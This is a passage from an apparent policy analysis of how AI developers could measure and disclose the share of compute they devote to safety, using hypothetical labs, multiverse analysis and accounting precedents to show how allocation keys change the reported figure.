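The treatment of final pretraining changes Lab A's safety share more than any other choice about its joint runs. It can also determine whether Lab A or a rival has the higher share, and whether Lab A's share rises or falls from year to year.

### One choice at a time

Counting all traceable safety compute and none of the joint runs gives Lab A 7.0%. Each row of this table changes one thing in that calculation:

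| Change | Calculation | Safety share | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by all compute | 7 ÷ 200 | 3.5% | −3.5 |
| Leave out safety evaluations | 7 − 3 | 4.0% | −3.0 |
| Count half of post-training | 7 + 4 | 11.0% | +4.0 |
| Count all dual-purpose research | 7 + 6 | 13.0% | +6.0 |
| Count half of final pretraining | 7 + 6 | 13.0% | +6.0 |
| Count all of final pretraining | 7 + 12 | 19.0% | +12.0 |

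Pretraining moves the figure most because it is Lab A's largest joint run. Lab A's final run is also fairly large compared with Denain and Wu's estimates for real companies. If final pretraining took 6 units instead of 12, counting all of it would add 6 points, the same as dual-purpose research.

Counting the safety material in post-training, where models learn to refuse dangerous requests, raises the share only from 7.0% to 7.4% if measured by tokens, or to 8.2% if measured by examples. Choosing to measure training data instead of counting half the run as safety makes more difference than choosing between tokens and examples.

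Dividing by all compute halves any share, so it lowers a 7.0% share by 3.5 points but would lower a 19.0% share by 9.5 points. The other changes add or subtract the same number of units whatever the starting share.

### All the choices together

A developer has to make these choices as a package. Suppose Lab A can count its safety evaluations or leave them out, and can count none, half or all of its dual-purpose research. For post-training it can count none, 5%, 15% or half, and for final pretraining none, half or all. That gives 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations. All of them include the 4 units of dedicated safety research and divide by R&D compute:

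**Safety share (%) = 4 + evaluations (0 or 3) + dual-purpose research (0, 3 or 6) + post-training (0, 0.4, 1.2 or 4) + pretraining (0, 6 or 12)**

The results run from 4.0% to 29.0%, with a median of 16.2%. Half of them fall between 11.2% and 20.0%. The maximum is below the 33.0% for stand-alone compute because no option here counts more than half of post-training. The choice for pretraining accounts for about 69% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and the choice for dual-purpose research accounts for 17%. The choices for post-training and evaluations account for 7% and 6%.

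Statisticians call this kind of exercise a multiverse analysis, a term that dates from 2016. Analyzing a dataset involves many small decisions, such as which outliers to drop, and a different set of reasonable decisions can give a different result. A multiverse analysis runs the reasonable combinations and reports all the results. *Multicurious*, a guide to the method by Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), includes an example with three ways to measure something, two ways to process the data, three statistical models and two ways to estimate them, which makes 36 results.

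Short and colleagues warn that each combination needs its own justification, because options that are sensible separately can fit together poorly. In 42 of Lab A's 72 combinations, the options fit poorly because they count a larger fraction of pretraining than of post-training as safety, although all of Lab A's safety material is in post-training. A lab whose safety researchers studied only raw pretrained models could perhaps justify that, but such a lab would be unusual. The other 30 results range from 4.0% to 23.0%, with a median of 11.0%.

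A specification curve displays such results and shows which decisions matter. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) sets out three steps. The analyst first lists every specification, or set of analytic decisions, that is justified, statistically valid and not redundant. The analyst then plots the results from smallest to largest and marks under each one the decisions that produced it. Finally, the analyst tests whether the results as a whole are compatible with no effect.

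They tried this on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to test the claim. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more for a feminine name, and only 37 were statistically significant. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the names among the storms 500 times. In 425 of the shuffled datasets, at least 37 results were significant, so the real data gave no better support for the claim than random names usually did.

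Only the first two steps apply to Lab A, because its shares are calculated from known quantities and there is no chance effect to test for. The ten lowest results on Lab A's curve all exclude pretraining, and the eight highest all include the whole run.

In published research, the size of a result tends to be less stable than its direction. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports on a project in which at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the effect sizes that could be compared were within a narrow margin of the original. But 74% of the 504 reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original study, and only 2% found the opposite effect. Most of the others were inconclusive.

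### Why the median is not a best estimate

The 72 results range from 4.0% to 29.0%, with a median of 16.2%. The median isn't a fair compromise, because it depends on which options are on the list. Without the option of counting all of pretraining, it would be 13.2%, and if every combination left pretraining out, it would be 10.2%, even though Lab A's compute is the same in each case.

Short and colleagues point out that a result isn't more likely to be correct just because more combinations produce it. Its frequency partly reflects how finely the analyst divided up the options. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman call the mistake of treating frequency as likelihood the "illusion of probability". They think it is hard to avoid, since readers faced with hundreds of results naturally look for the most common one.

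The median can be badly wrong even when a true value exists. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) simulated data in which inflammation increased depression, with a true effect of 0.20 on a standardized scale. They analyzed the data in 1,216 ways without checking whether each way made sense. The median estimate was 0.01, which would suggest that inflammation has practically no effect.

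Many of the analyses were poor. Some measured inflammation with a single unreliable marker. Others adjusted for fatigue. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression caused fatigue, so adjusting for it distorted the relationship between them. By Del Giudice and Gangestad's criteria, about 99% of the specifications should not have been included.

Lab A's case is different because there is no true safety share for the median to estimate. Lab A would save 7.0% of its compute by stopping its safety work, while a safety-only program would need 33.0%. Both figures can be correct, and a number halfway between them doesn't measure either quantity.

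### Comparing two labs

Safety shares don't always rank developers correctly, even when every lab uses the same key. The level of a share is arbitrary, and the lab with the higher share isn't always the one that gave safety more of its compute.

Lab B, a second invented developer, also has 100 units of R&D compute. It uses 8 units for dedicated safety research, twice as many as Lab A, and 1 for safety evaluations. Its joint runs are much smaller than Lab A's, with 4 units for final pretraining, 3 for post-training and 2 for dual-purpose research. The remaining compute goes to capability experiments (80 units) and capability evaluations (2 units). We suppose its post-training has the same proportion of safety material as Lab A's and that, as at Lab A, 20% of its research staff work on safety.

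| Allocation key | Lab A | Lab B | Higher share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research only | 4.0% | 8.0% | Lab B |
| All traceable safety compute | 7.0% | 9.0% | Lab B |
| Joint runs in proportion to traceable compute | 9.5% | 9.9% | Lab B |
| Training data, by tokens | 10.4% | 10.2% | Lab A |
| Training data, by examples | 11.2% | 10.5% | Lab A |
| Headcount | 12.2% | 10.8% | Lab A |
| Primary purpose, with dual-purpose research labeled safety | 13.0% | 11.0% | Lab A |
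| Shapley value, if safety alone would need half the final run and all dual-purpose research | 15.0% | 11.8% | Lab A |
| Equal split, or Shapley value if safety alone would need every joint run | 20.0% | 13.5% | Lab A |
| Stand-alone compute | 33.0% | 18.0% | Lab A |

Lab A ranks higher in seven of the ten results and Lab B in three, with the equal split and the matching Shapley value counted as one result.

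You can find the point where the ranking flips by supposing that both labs count the same fraction *k* of their joint compute as safety. Lab A's share is then 7 + 26*k* and Lab B's is 9 + 9*k*. Lab B leads as long as

**9 + 9*k* > 7 + 26*k*, or *k* < 2/17**

which is about 12%. So Lab B leads if both labs count a tenth of their joint compute, and Lab A leads if they count a fifth, as they do under the headcount key.

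Before any joint compute is counted, Lab B's safety share is 2 points higher because it does more safety-only work. Splitting joint compute equally between safety and capabilities reverses the order because Lab A has nearly three times as much of it, mostly from training the model it sells. Lab A's final pretraining and post-training alone add 10 points to its share, more than Lab B gets from all its safety-only runs. A reader who saw only the resulting 20.0% and 13.5% would probably assume that Lab A had the larger safety research program.

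A few margins are too small to mean much. Lab B leads by 0.4 points on the proportional key and trails by a quarter of a point when safety material is measured in tokens. If safety material made up 10% of the tokens in Lab B's post-training instead of 5%, the lab would still be slightly behind, but at 15% it would be ahead.

Lab A has the higher share in 59 of the 72 combinations and Lab B in 10, with 3 ties. This split isn't strong evidence for Lab A, for the same reason that the median isn't a best estimate. Two-thirds of the combinations count at least half of pretraining, which favors the lab with the bigger run. In the 24 that count none of it, Lab A has the higher share in 12 and Lab B in 10, with 2 ties, so Lab B leads only when pretraining is left out.

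All these comparisons assume that the labs use the same key. If each lab could choose its own, either could appear to give safety more than four times as large a share as the other. Lab A could report 33.0% against Lab B's 8.0%, or Lab B could report 18.0% against Lab A's 4.0%.

### Comparing one lab over time

Even if a developer uses the same allocation key every year, the choice of key can determine whether its safety share appears to rise or fall. Tracking a single developer still seems safer than comparing different developers, since its definitions and records are more likely to stay the same.

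Suppose Lab A doubles its final pretraining run from 12 units to 24 and changes nothing else. Its R&D compute rises from 100 units to 112. Dedicated safety research stays at 4 units, so its share falls from 4.0% to 3.6%. Under an equal split, half of the 12 new units count as safety, so the compute counted as safety rises from 20 units to 26 and its share rises from 20.0% to 23.2%.

New compute raises the safety share only if the fraction of it that the key counts as safety is higher than the existing share.

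| Allocation key | Fraction of the new compute counted as safety | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research only | 0% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| All traceable safety compute | 0% | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Proportional to traceable compute | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Headcount | 20% | 12.2% | 13.0% |
| Shapley value, less generous version | 25% | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| Equal split | 50% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
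| Stand-alone compute | 100% | 33.0% | 40.2% |

The primary-purpose key and both versions of the training-data key count none of pretraining, so their shares fall too. Of the ten results, five fall, four rise and one stays the same. In the 72 combinations, the share falls whenever Lab A counts none of the pretraining run and rises whenever it counts half or all of it, regardless of the other choices.

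A company that used an equal split in both years, and applied it correctly, could therefore announce a growing commitment to safety when all it had done was train a bigger model. Conversely, a reader who saw dedicated research fall from 4.0% to 3.6% might conclude that Lab A had cut its safety program, when the safety teams had as much compute as before.

### Are weak keys responsible?

Anyone can get a wide range, and a few reversals, by including bad methods. Del Giudice and Gangestad raise this objection to multiverse analysis, noting that five decisions with two options each produce 32 combinations. If only one option is justified for each decision, 31 of those combinations don't belong in the analysis, and they can easily obscure the result of the one that does.

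Disagreement about methods can be hard to tell from disagreement about the question, as a study of immigration shows. For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, while 16.9% were significantly positive. Engzell's reply, *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), pointed out that the teams were testing several hypotheses. The data included at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, from pensions to housing. Immigration could affect support for pensions and for housing differently, so some estimates could differ without any of them being wrong.

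Rohrer and colleagues describe a similar dispute over another set of multiverse analyses. When a critic specified exactly what the analyses were supposed to estimate, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the spread in results.

Someone could fairly say the same about Lab A's two highest results, since the stand-alone shares add up to more than 100% and the equal split depends on how many purposes the developer lists. One way to test the objection, without settling whether those keys are legitimate, is to drop the keys a skeptic dislikes and check the results that remain. Simonsohn and colleagues did something similar with the hurricane study when they accepted its disputed choices about outliers and control variables and showed that its finding was still fragile.

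If we drop stand-alone compute, the equal split and the Shapley value that matches it, eight results remain for Lab A, from 4.0% to 15.0%. The spread shrinks from 29 percentage points to 11, so the methods the skeptic objects to account for most of it. The highest remaining result is still almost four times the lowest. If the skeptic also rejects the 4.0% result because it leaves out safety evaluations, the range is 7.0% to 15.0%, roughly a factor of two.

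The comparison between the labs still reverses, though. Lab B leads on three of the eight results and Lab A on five. It also reverses if the skeptic accepts only two keys, traceable compute and primary purpose. Lab B leads by 9.0% to 7.0% on the first, and Lab A by 13.0% to 11.0% on the second. The two calculations differ only in whether they count dual-purpose research, here work on reward models, as safety. That research takes up 6 units at Lab A and 2 at Lab B, so its classification alone is enough to change which lab comes first.

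The reversal over time is more fragile. Only two of the eight remaining results rise when Lab A doubles its pretraining. Headcount rises from 12.2% to 13.0%, and the less generous Shapley value rises from 15.0% to 16.1%. A skeptic could reject headcount as too loosely related to compute and the Shapley value as too dependent on a guess, which would leave six results that all fall or stay the same.

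## Does the purpose of the figure decide which key to use?

A reader can accept all of Lab A's results and still object that a key only has to suit one question. Two tenants can sensibly divide the cost of repainting by floor area and the cost of coffee by headcount. On this view, the range from 4% to 33% mixes answers to different questions, and anyone who states a purpose gets a much narrower range. The objection is largely right about limits on capability research and partly right about promises to fund safety. It is weaker for comparisons between developers, which people make for several reasons.

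### Limiting capability research

Westover and Sheffield wrote their definition of "capabilities activities" for laws or voluntary commitments that restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count safety work as capabilities than the reverse, because such a restriction is useful only if it substantially slows AI progress. Counting a harmless interpretability project as capabilities work means the company does a little less interpretability, but if a better training method counts as safety work, the company can keep improving its models and the restriction has little effect.

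Their definition excludes some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They also want companies to keep giving outsiders access to models, because access spreads power and information about what the models can do. If the boundaries prove too hard to judge, they would consider dropping these two exclusions, and all of Lab A's R&D might then count as capabilities.

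With the exclusions in place, Lab A's final pretraining and capability experiments are clearly capabilities work. Dual-purpose research is too, because doubtful cases are counted as capabilities. Post-training also counts because it makes the model better at mathematics and coding. Lab A might persuade a regulator that some of its post-training was narrow product development, but that part still wouldn't count as safety. In total, capabilities work takes up 93 units, leaving 4 units of dedicated safety research and 3 of safety evaluations, for a safety share of 7.0%.

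The safety evaluations could arguably count as capabilities work, because a test of hacking ability can both warn a company about misuse and show its engineers what to train next. If they are counted that way, the share is 4.0%. It could be lower still if a strict regulator decided that some of the interpretability research helped with ordinary training. The capability evaluations arguably don't belong under capabilities, because measuring a finished model doesn't improve it, but excluding them wouldn't make them safety work.

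So this purpose settles most of the range, but it doesn't make the result a good safety share. Westover and Sheffield aren't very concerned about how their definition classifies an activity that uses little compute, which is reasonable for a cap. But moving the 3 units of safety evaluations to capabilities raises Lab A's capabilities total from 93 to 96, or about 3%, while cutting its safety share by 43%.

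A regulator limiting capability research also has little reason to look at the safety share, because the share of all compute used for capabilities R&D is a more direct measure. Dean and Larsen give an example in which a company cuts capabilities R&D from 64% of its compute to 19%, while R&D with minimal effects on capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. If all of the latter is safety research, safety goes from 5.9% of R&D (4 ÷ 68) to 36.7% (11 ÷ 30). Safety research has less than tripled as a share of all compute, and the rest of the increase comes from the fall in total R&D.

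### Checking a promise to fund safety

A developer that promises to fund safety is promising to give up compute it could have used for other things, so the natural figure to report is the amount it gives up. For Lab A, that is the 7 units of traceable safety compute. The figure excludes the joint runs because Lab A would have done them anyway to build its product.

Even the 7 units may overstate what Lab A gives up to keep its promise. If large customers refuse to buy a model that hasn't passed safety tests, Lab A would do its 3 units of safety evaluations anyway, and it gives up only the other 4. Lab A may also have used compute for safety before it made the promise. If it used 5 of 80 units the year before and uses 7 of 100 now, keeping the old share would have taken 6.25 units, so the promise accounts for at most 0.75 units beyond ordinary growth.

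Some sacrifices for safety don't use any safety compute. Gan cites Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company says it has held back some releases, or offered a model to fewer people at first, to give its safeguards time to catch up. Delaying an important product by a month could easily be a bigger sacrifice than several units of compute, but it wouldn't appear in the reported safety share under any allocation key.

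Traceable compute is therefore the best key for this purpose when the promise is about extra resources. If a developer instead promised that 15% of its post-training examples would be safety material, an auditor should count examples, however little compute they use. The key should match the wording of the promise, and OpenAI's 2023 pledge was hard to check largely because its wording didn't make clear which key to use.

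### Comparing developers

When comparing labs, it matters more to use the same key for all of them than to find the ideal one. Audited reports like those Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* could get developers to use a common key. Someone would still have to choose that key, and the choice can determine whether Lab A or Lab B ranks first.

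Stating the purpose more precisely helps, but it can produce two good answers that disagree. A researcher looking for the larger program of alignment and interpretability work should use dedicated safety research, where Lab B leads by 8.0% to 4.0%. A hospital choosing between the two labs' products cares more about the work on the released models. Lab B's release program takes up 10 units, with 4 for final pretraining, 3 for post-training, 2 for capability evaluations and 1 for safety evaluations. If 15% of post-training counts as safety, its share is 1.45 ÷ 10, or 14.5%, against 16.2% for Lab A. (The hospital would learn more from the test results than from either percentage.)

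A public league table has to serve both readers. Traceable compute is probably the best single key for it, because two people sorting the same jobs are more likely to agree on which jobs are only for safety than on how much of a pretraining run counts as safety. But a lab that does its safety work in post-training will rank below one that does the same amount in separate experiments.

### Deciding how to divide compute

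Gan uses an economic model to study whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. The model covers a period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. In the model, a regulator tries to minimize the probability that people lose control of AI during that period, while limiting customers' loss of service and the delay to each advance.

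More capability research speeds up progress, with diminishing returns. In the baseline, speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so halving the compute for capability research reduces speed to about 71% of its original level. The 18-month period would then take about 25 months if the lab's total compute stayed fixed, but it takes about 22 because that compute keeps growing. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers all later risk.

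Gan starts from a 75% probability of catastrophe, borrowed from an AI Futures Project example. Raising safety research from 5% to 14.8% of compute, with the extra taken from customers, reduces this to 57.7%. Doing more of the safety research early, with the same total loss to customers, reduces it to 51.0%. Taking compute from capability research instead gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models. Which source hurts customers less depends mainly on how much of the compute freed at the end they could use.

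The baseline has no work that advances both purposes. Gan adds it in a later exercise, where a regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. In 3 of the 13 possibilities, each unit of safety compute also does the work of 0.2 units of capability research:

**Effective capability research = capability research + 0.2 × safety research**

A lab with 50% in capability research and 5% in safety then makes the same progress as a lab with 51% in capability research. If Lab A's 6 units of dual-purpose research fit this description, they would count as 6 units of safety and 1.2 of capability, rather than being divided between the two. The total, 7.2, can exceed 6 because Gan is adding up effects, and one run can have both.

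In the ten possibilities without this overlap, the regulator's fixed rule came within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice available to someone who knew the technology. With the overlap, the gap was as large as 5.9 points. However, Gan assumed the 0.2 figure, and nobody has measured it for a real research program.

An allocation key can still affect the model's results through the starting shares. If all of Lab A's joint runs count as capability, 46.5% of its total compute goes to capability, 3.5% to safety and 50% to customers, with the safeguard classifiers counted under customers. An equal split changes the shares to 40%, 10% and 50%. In Gan's calculations, a smaller capability share favors taking the extra safety compute from customers, while a larger safety share favors taking it from capability research. The equal split changes both shares in these directions, so its net effect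 isn't obvious. Counting the joint runs as capability fits the model better, because Gan asks what happens when a lab moves a unit of compute into safety research, and expanding safety research doesn't require a second pretraining run.

Gan's approach avoids a problem that the American accounting theorist Arthur Thomas thought had no solution. In two studies published in 1969 and 1974, Thomas argued that accountants can't show any allocation of a joint cost to be correct, because there is nothing to check it against. He called such allocations incorrigible, meaning that no evidence could refute them. No experiment could show that safety's part of Lab A's 12 pretraining units is 6 rather than 3. Two replies to Thomas seem sound, but neither shows that he was mistaken. The first is that evidence can refute some related claims. If Lab A ended its safety work and freed 10 units, the prediction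 that it would free 7 would be wrong. But the compute saved is a different quantity from safety's part of the pretraining run. The second is that people can have good reasons to agree on a rule that isn't correct in Thomas's sense, as tenants do when they sign a lease, but their agreement only binds them to the rule and doesn't make it correct.

### The call for 25%

In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks developers to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The percentage would rise with further progress. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of the attack discussed below, scores 169.

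Both numbers come from a comparison with nuclear power. The 25% is the midpoint of a low-end estimate that safety makes up 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs. For the 205, ptd compares the roughly $700 billion in damage from Chernobyl with $3–6 billion from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. Going from 169 to 205 is 7.2 doublings, or about 150-fold, which turns $3–6 billion into roughly $440–880 billion. ptd admits that this is heavily simplified and that 25% isn't enough, but hopes that companies might agree to it and so set a precedent.

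The nuclear percentage needs an allocation key too. A reactor's main coolant carries heat away to make electricity and keeps the core from melting. An engineer who counted half the cooling system as safety equipment would get a higher percentage than one who counted only the emergency pumps.

The amount of compute Lab A would have to move to meet the 25% depends heavily on the key. Suppose its R&D total stays at 100 units and any extra safety compute comes from capability experiments. If only dedicated safety research counts, Lab A has to move 21 units to get from 4 to 25, which cuts its capability experiments from 64 units to 43. Under an equal split it already has 20.0%, so it moves 5 units and keeps 59 for capability experiments. Under Gan's square-root assumption, with all joint runs counted as capability, moving 21 units would slow Lab A's progress by about 12%, and moving 5 would slow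 it by about 3%.

A quarter of all compute would be a much bigger demand, at 50 of Lab A's 200 units. Dedicated research could reach that only by taking 46 units from the capability experiments. If a commitment doesn't state the key and the total, companies could sign it while agreeing to very different things.

### What each key rewards

Once a percentage becomes a target, a developer can also meet it by relabeling or reorganizing its work. Suppose Lab A adds a few safety measurements to 10 units of its capability experiments and calls those experiments joint runs. The measurements use almost no compute, and the experiments are otherwise the same. The last column of this table gives the resulting shares.

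| Allocation key | Share now | Units to move from capability experiments to reach 25% | Share if 10 units of those experiments become joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research only | 4.0% | 21 | 4.0% |
| All traceable safety compute | 7.0% | 18 | 7.0% |
| Proportional to traceable compute | 9.5% | 11.5 | 10.9% |
| Headcount, with the same staff | 12.2% | 12.8 | 14.2% |
| Equal split | 20.0% | 5 | 25.0% |
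| Stand-alone compute | 33.0% | Already above 25% | 43.0% |

Under an equal split, Lab A meets the target without giving its safety researchers any more compute. Developers have an incentive to bundle under this key, because half of a run counts as safety compute as soon as safety is one of its purposes. The incentive is twice as large under stand-alone compute, where a developer can also raise its reported figure by arguing that its safety work depends on more of the lab.

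Under the two narrowest keys, a lab gains nothing by bundling, but it can raise its share by moving safety work out of post-training and into a separate experiment, even if the work was more useful where it was. These keys also discourage methods that make a model both safer and more capable, since such work doesn't count. That is an acceptable drawback if the rule is meant to slow capability research, but counterproductive if it is meant to produce safer models. Companies can still cheat by labeling a capability project as safety, and Dean and Larsen list this kind of misclassification among the attacks on their scheme that worry them most.

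Keys based on training data give labs an incentive to pad that data. Lab A can split one long safety conversation into ten short ones if it counts examples, or write longer refusals if it counts tokens. Neither would change its share much, because it has only 8 units in post-training.

The AI Futures Project's rule, which counts published work toward the safety minimum whatever its purpose, creates a more useful incentive because a company that relabels a valuable training method as safety work has to show it to its competitors. The example minimums are strict enough to make relabeling tempting. With 70% of compute serving outside users and 25% in published work, only 5% is left for everything else. For Lab A that is 10 units, fewer than the 12 it uses for final pretraining.

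## What would a developer have to disclose for its percentage to be interpretable?

A safety share is interpretable if a reader who disagrees with the allocation key can recalculate the share with a different one. To do that, the reader needs the amounts behind the percentage. Charity accountants and environmental analysts face the same problem with shared costs, and both already follow rules about what to publish.

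### What charities disclose

Suppose a charity spends $6 million on clinics, $1 million on fundraising, $1 million on administration and $2 million on a leaflet that lists the warning signs of a stroke and ends with a donation form. Donors often judge charities by the program ratio, the share of spending that goes to the charity's work. This charity's ratio is 60% if the leaflet counts as fundraising, 70% if half of the leaflet counts as program work, and 80% if all of it does.

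US accounting rules (ASC 958-720) let a charity split the cost of such a leaflet only if it passes tests of purpose, audience and content. To pass the content test, the leaflet has to urge readers to do something for the cause besides giving money, such as having their blood pressure checked. If the leaflet fails any test, its whole cost generally counts as fundraising, so the charity has to justify reporting anything above the lowest ratio.

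A charity that does split the cost has to disclose the kind of activity, the total cost, and the amount assigned to each function. In the example, the note would list a total of $2 million, with $1 million for programs and $1 million for fundraising. A donor who distrusts the even split can subtract the $1 million from program spending and get a program share of 60%, without knowing why the charity split the cost evenly.

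The rules also describe three common ways to split a joint cost. A charity can count physical units, such as the lines of text about strokes and the lines asking for money. It can also divide the joint cost in proportion to each function's direct costs, or in proportion to its estimate of what each function would have cost by itself. The equivalents for an AI developer would be counting tokens, or dividing joint runs in proportion to either traceable compute or stand-alone compute. The charity may use any rational and systematic method, as long as it applies the method consistently.

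In 2016 an update from the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), ASU 2016-14, required nonprofits to disclose more about their expenses. According to the accounting firm MD CPAs, nonprofits already had to disclose certain information about joint costs, and the update also required them to describe their methods for allocating costs between program and support functions. Deloitte's *FASB Overhauls Guidance on Presentation of Financial Statements for Not-for-Profit Entities* quotes another requirement, to report expenses both by nature (such as salaries and rent) and by function. Before the update, only voluntary health and welfare organizations had to include a full statement of functional expenses, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

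Describing a method is less useful than giving the amounts, though. KPMG calls the new disclosure qualitative, so a charity can comply by naming its methods. PBMares, another accounting firm, gives examples such as allocating a building's depreciation by floor area and salaries by estimated time. If Lab A wrote only that it divides training runs by token count, a reader still couldn't recalculate the share.

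Accountants have a precedent for changes of method too. BDO's *Lessons Learned from Implementing ASU 2016-14* advises nonprofits that change how they treat certain costs to adjust the previous year's numbers so the two years remain comparable.

Financial reporting has a precedent for publishing a definition that nobody has standardized. RSM reports that ASU 2024-03, a newer rule for businesses, requires a company to disclose its total selling expenses and, once a year, how it defines them. Two companies can define the term differently, but investors can see that they do. AI developers could likewise publish their definitions of safety well before anyone agrees on a common one.

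These disclosures help only people who read the notes. A donor who compares two charities' program ratios on a website may never learn that one of them split the cost of a leaflet between programs and fundraising, and a news report about a safety share will probably repeat the percentage without its conditions. Showing a second percentage, calculated with a different key, next to the first makes the dependence on the key harder to miss. Environmental analysts already have to do something similar.

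### What environmental analysts disclose

A life-cycle assessment adds up the emissions from making, using and disposing of a product. It needs an allocation key whenever one process makes several products. Suppose a mill turns a tonne of soybeans into 800 kg of meal and 200 kg of oil, and emits 500 kg of carbon dioxide. The oil sells for three times as much per kilogram as the meal.

| Key | Oil's part of the emissions | Emissions per kg of oil | Emissions per kg of meal |
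|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 20%, or 100 kg | 0.50 kg | 0.50 kg |
| Economic value | 43%, or 214 kg | 1.07 kg | 0.36 kg |

The oil's footprint more than doubles when the analyst switches from mass to value, though the mill emits exactly as much as before.

ISO 14044, the international standard for these assessments, tells analysts to avoid allocation where they can, for instance by dividing the process into parts that each make one product. If they can't, they should allocate emissions by a physical relationship between the products and the emissions or, failing that, by something like economic value. The allocated shares must add up to the original total. When several methods seem applicable, analysts must run a sensitivity analysis to show how the result would change under another method.

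These rules all apply to Lab A. Avoiding allocation means checking whether a "joint" project is really a bundle of separate jobs, some of them purely for safety. That might reduce the 6 units of dual-purpose research, but it won't help with a training run that combines safety and coding tasks in one update. Under the rule about totals, the lab can't use stand-alone compute as its allocation key, because the resulting shares add up to 126%.

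The sensitivity analysis is the most useful of the three, but a lab could choose two keys that give similar results. Lab A could report 10.4% from counting tokens and 11.2% from counting examples, and a reader would conclude that the key hardly matters. The second key should therefore treat the joint runs very differently from the first. For example, Lab A could report 7.0% from counting none of the joint runs and 20.0% from counting half of each.

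### The list

A developer would have to disclose eight items for its safety share to be interpretable. The last column shows how much each can change or distort a figure for Lab A.

| Item | What the developer states | Effect at Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of safety | The kinds of work it includes, with borderline cases | Labeling dual-purpose research as safety raises 7.0% to 13.0% |
| Denominator | Which compute is in the total, including idle chips and partners' use | 7.0% of R&D compute is 3.5% of all compute |
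| Unit | The unit and the conversion ratio for each chip | Dedicated research is 4.0% in H100-equivalents but 11.1% in raw GPU-hours if it runs on older chips |
| Period | Start and end dates | Dedicated research is 2.7% in a pretraining week and 4.5% in an ordinary one |
| Key for each joint run | The run's size, the fraction counted as safety and the reason | 7.0% to 33.0% |
| Evaluations and safeguard classifiers | Their size and whether the share includes them | Leaving out safety evaluations lowers 7.0% to 4.0% |
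| A second key | The share under a key that treats joint runs very differently | 7.0% next to 20.0% |
| Restatement | Earlier figures recalculated whenever the key changes | A change from examples to tokens looks like a fall from 11.2% to 10.4% |

Most importantly, the developer would have to disclose the sizes of its joint runs, because readers could then recalculate the percentage under almost any allocation key, including ones the developer didn't think of.

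### A specimen for Lab A

Suppose Lab A used its compute in 2025 exactly as it did in 2026, but counted training examples in the first year and tokens in the second. Its second disclosure could look like this:

> **Compute for safety at Lab A, January 1 to December 31, 2026.** Safety accounted for 10.4% of our R&D compute, which is all the compute we used to research, train and evaluate models. We measure compute in H100-equivalent hours and convert other chips by their peak 8-bit operations per second. We had no idle chips. Safety work means alignment and interpretability research, tests for dangerous knowledge, deception and weak safeguards, and training that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests. We count all of dedicated safety research (4% of R&D compute) and safety evaluations (3%) as safety, and none of capability experiments (64%) or capability evaluations (3%), because each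 had one purpose. The rest was joint compute. We count none of final pretraining (12% of R&D compute), because we added no safety text. Post-training (8%) adds 0.4 points, because safety material made up 5% of its tokens. Dual-purpose research (6%), which includes reward-model research, adds 3 points, because we split it evenly for lack of a better basis. The safety share would be 7.0% if we counted no joint compute as safety, and 20.0% if we counted half of every joint run. For every 100 units of R&D compute, we used another 95 to serve customers and 5 for safeguard classifiers, and the 10.4% includes neither. For 2025 we reported 11.2%, based on safety material's share of post-training examples. We now use its share of tokens, which gives 10.4% for 2025 as well.

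To check the headline figure, a reader multiplies each line by its fraction and adds the results:

**(8 × 5%) + (6 × 50%) + 3 + 4 = 10.4**

A reader who thinks reward-model research is capability work can change its safety allocation from 50% to zero and get 7.4%. A reader who would allocate half of final pretraining to safety gets 16.4%. The safety share of all compute, with the classifiers included, is (10.4 + 5) / 200, or 7.7%. If Lab B published the same table, anyone could apply one key to both labs instead of comparing headline figures based on different keys.

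Everything here is a percentage, so Lab A doesn't have to reveal how many chips it has. A much shorter version would give three numbers: 7% for safety-only runs, 26% for joint runs and 67% for capability-only runs. A reader could calculate the lower and upper limits, the proportional split and the equal split from these, but couldn't treat pretraining differently from dual-purpose research.

Neither version proves that the 64 units of capability experiments have only one purpose. To check that, readers need descriptions of the projects or confirmation from a trustworthy person who has seen the records.

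### How the 2026 proposals compare

The AI Futures Project's proposal is the most detailed. A company would sort its logged workloads with a mixture of AI and human judgment, and the audited report that Dean and Larsen want it to publish would contain:

- an overall estimate of how the company used its compute
- an overview of the method for making and auditing the estimate
- possible mistakes, discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate
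- the conversion ratios between chips
- descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute

The proposal covers the definition, the denominator, the unit and the period, and it puts safeguard classifiers on their own line. It also has a clear allocation key, which counts all joint safety and capabilities work as capabilities.

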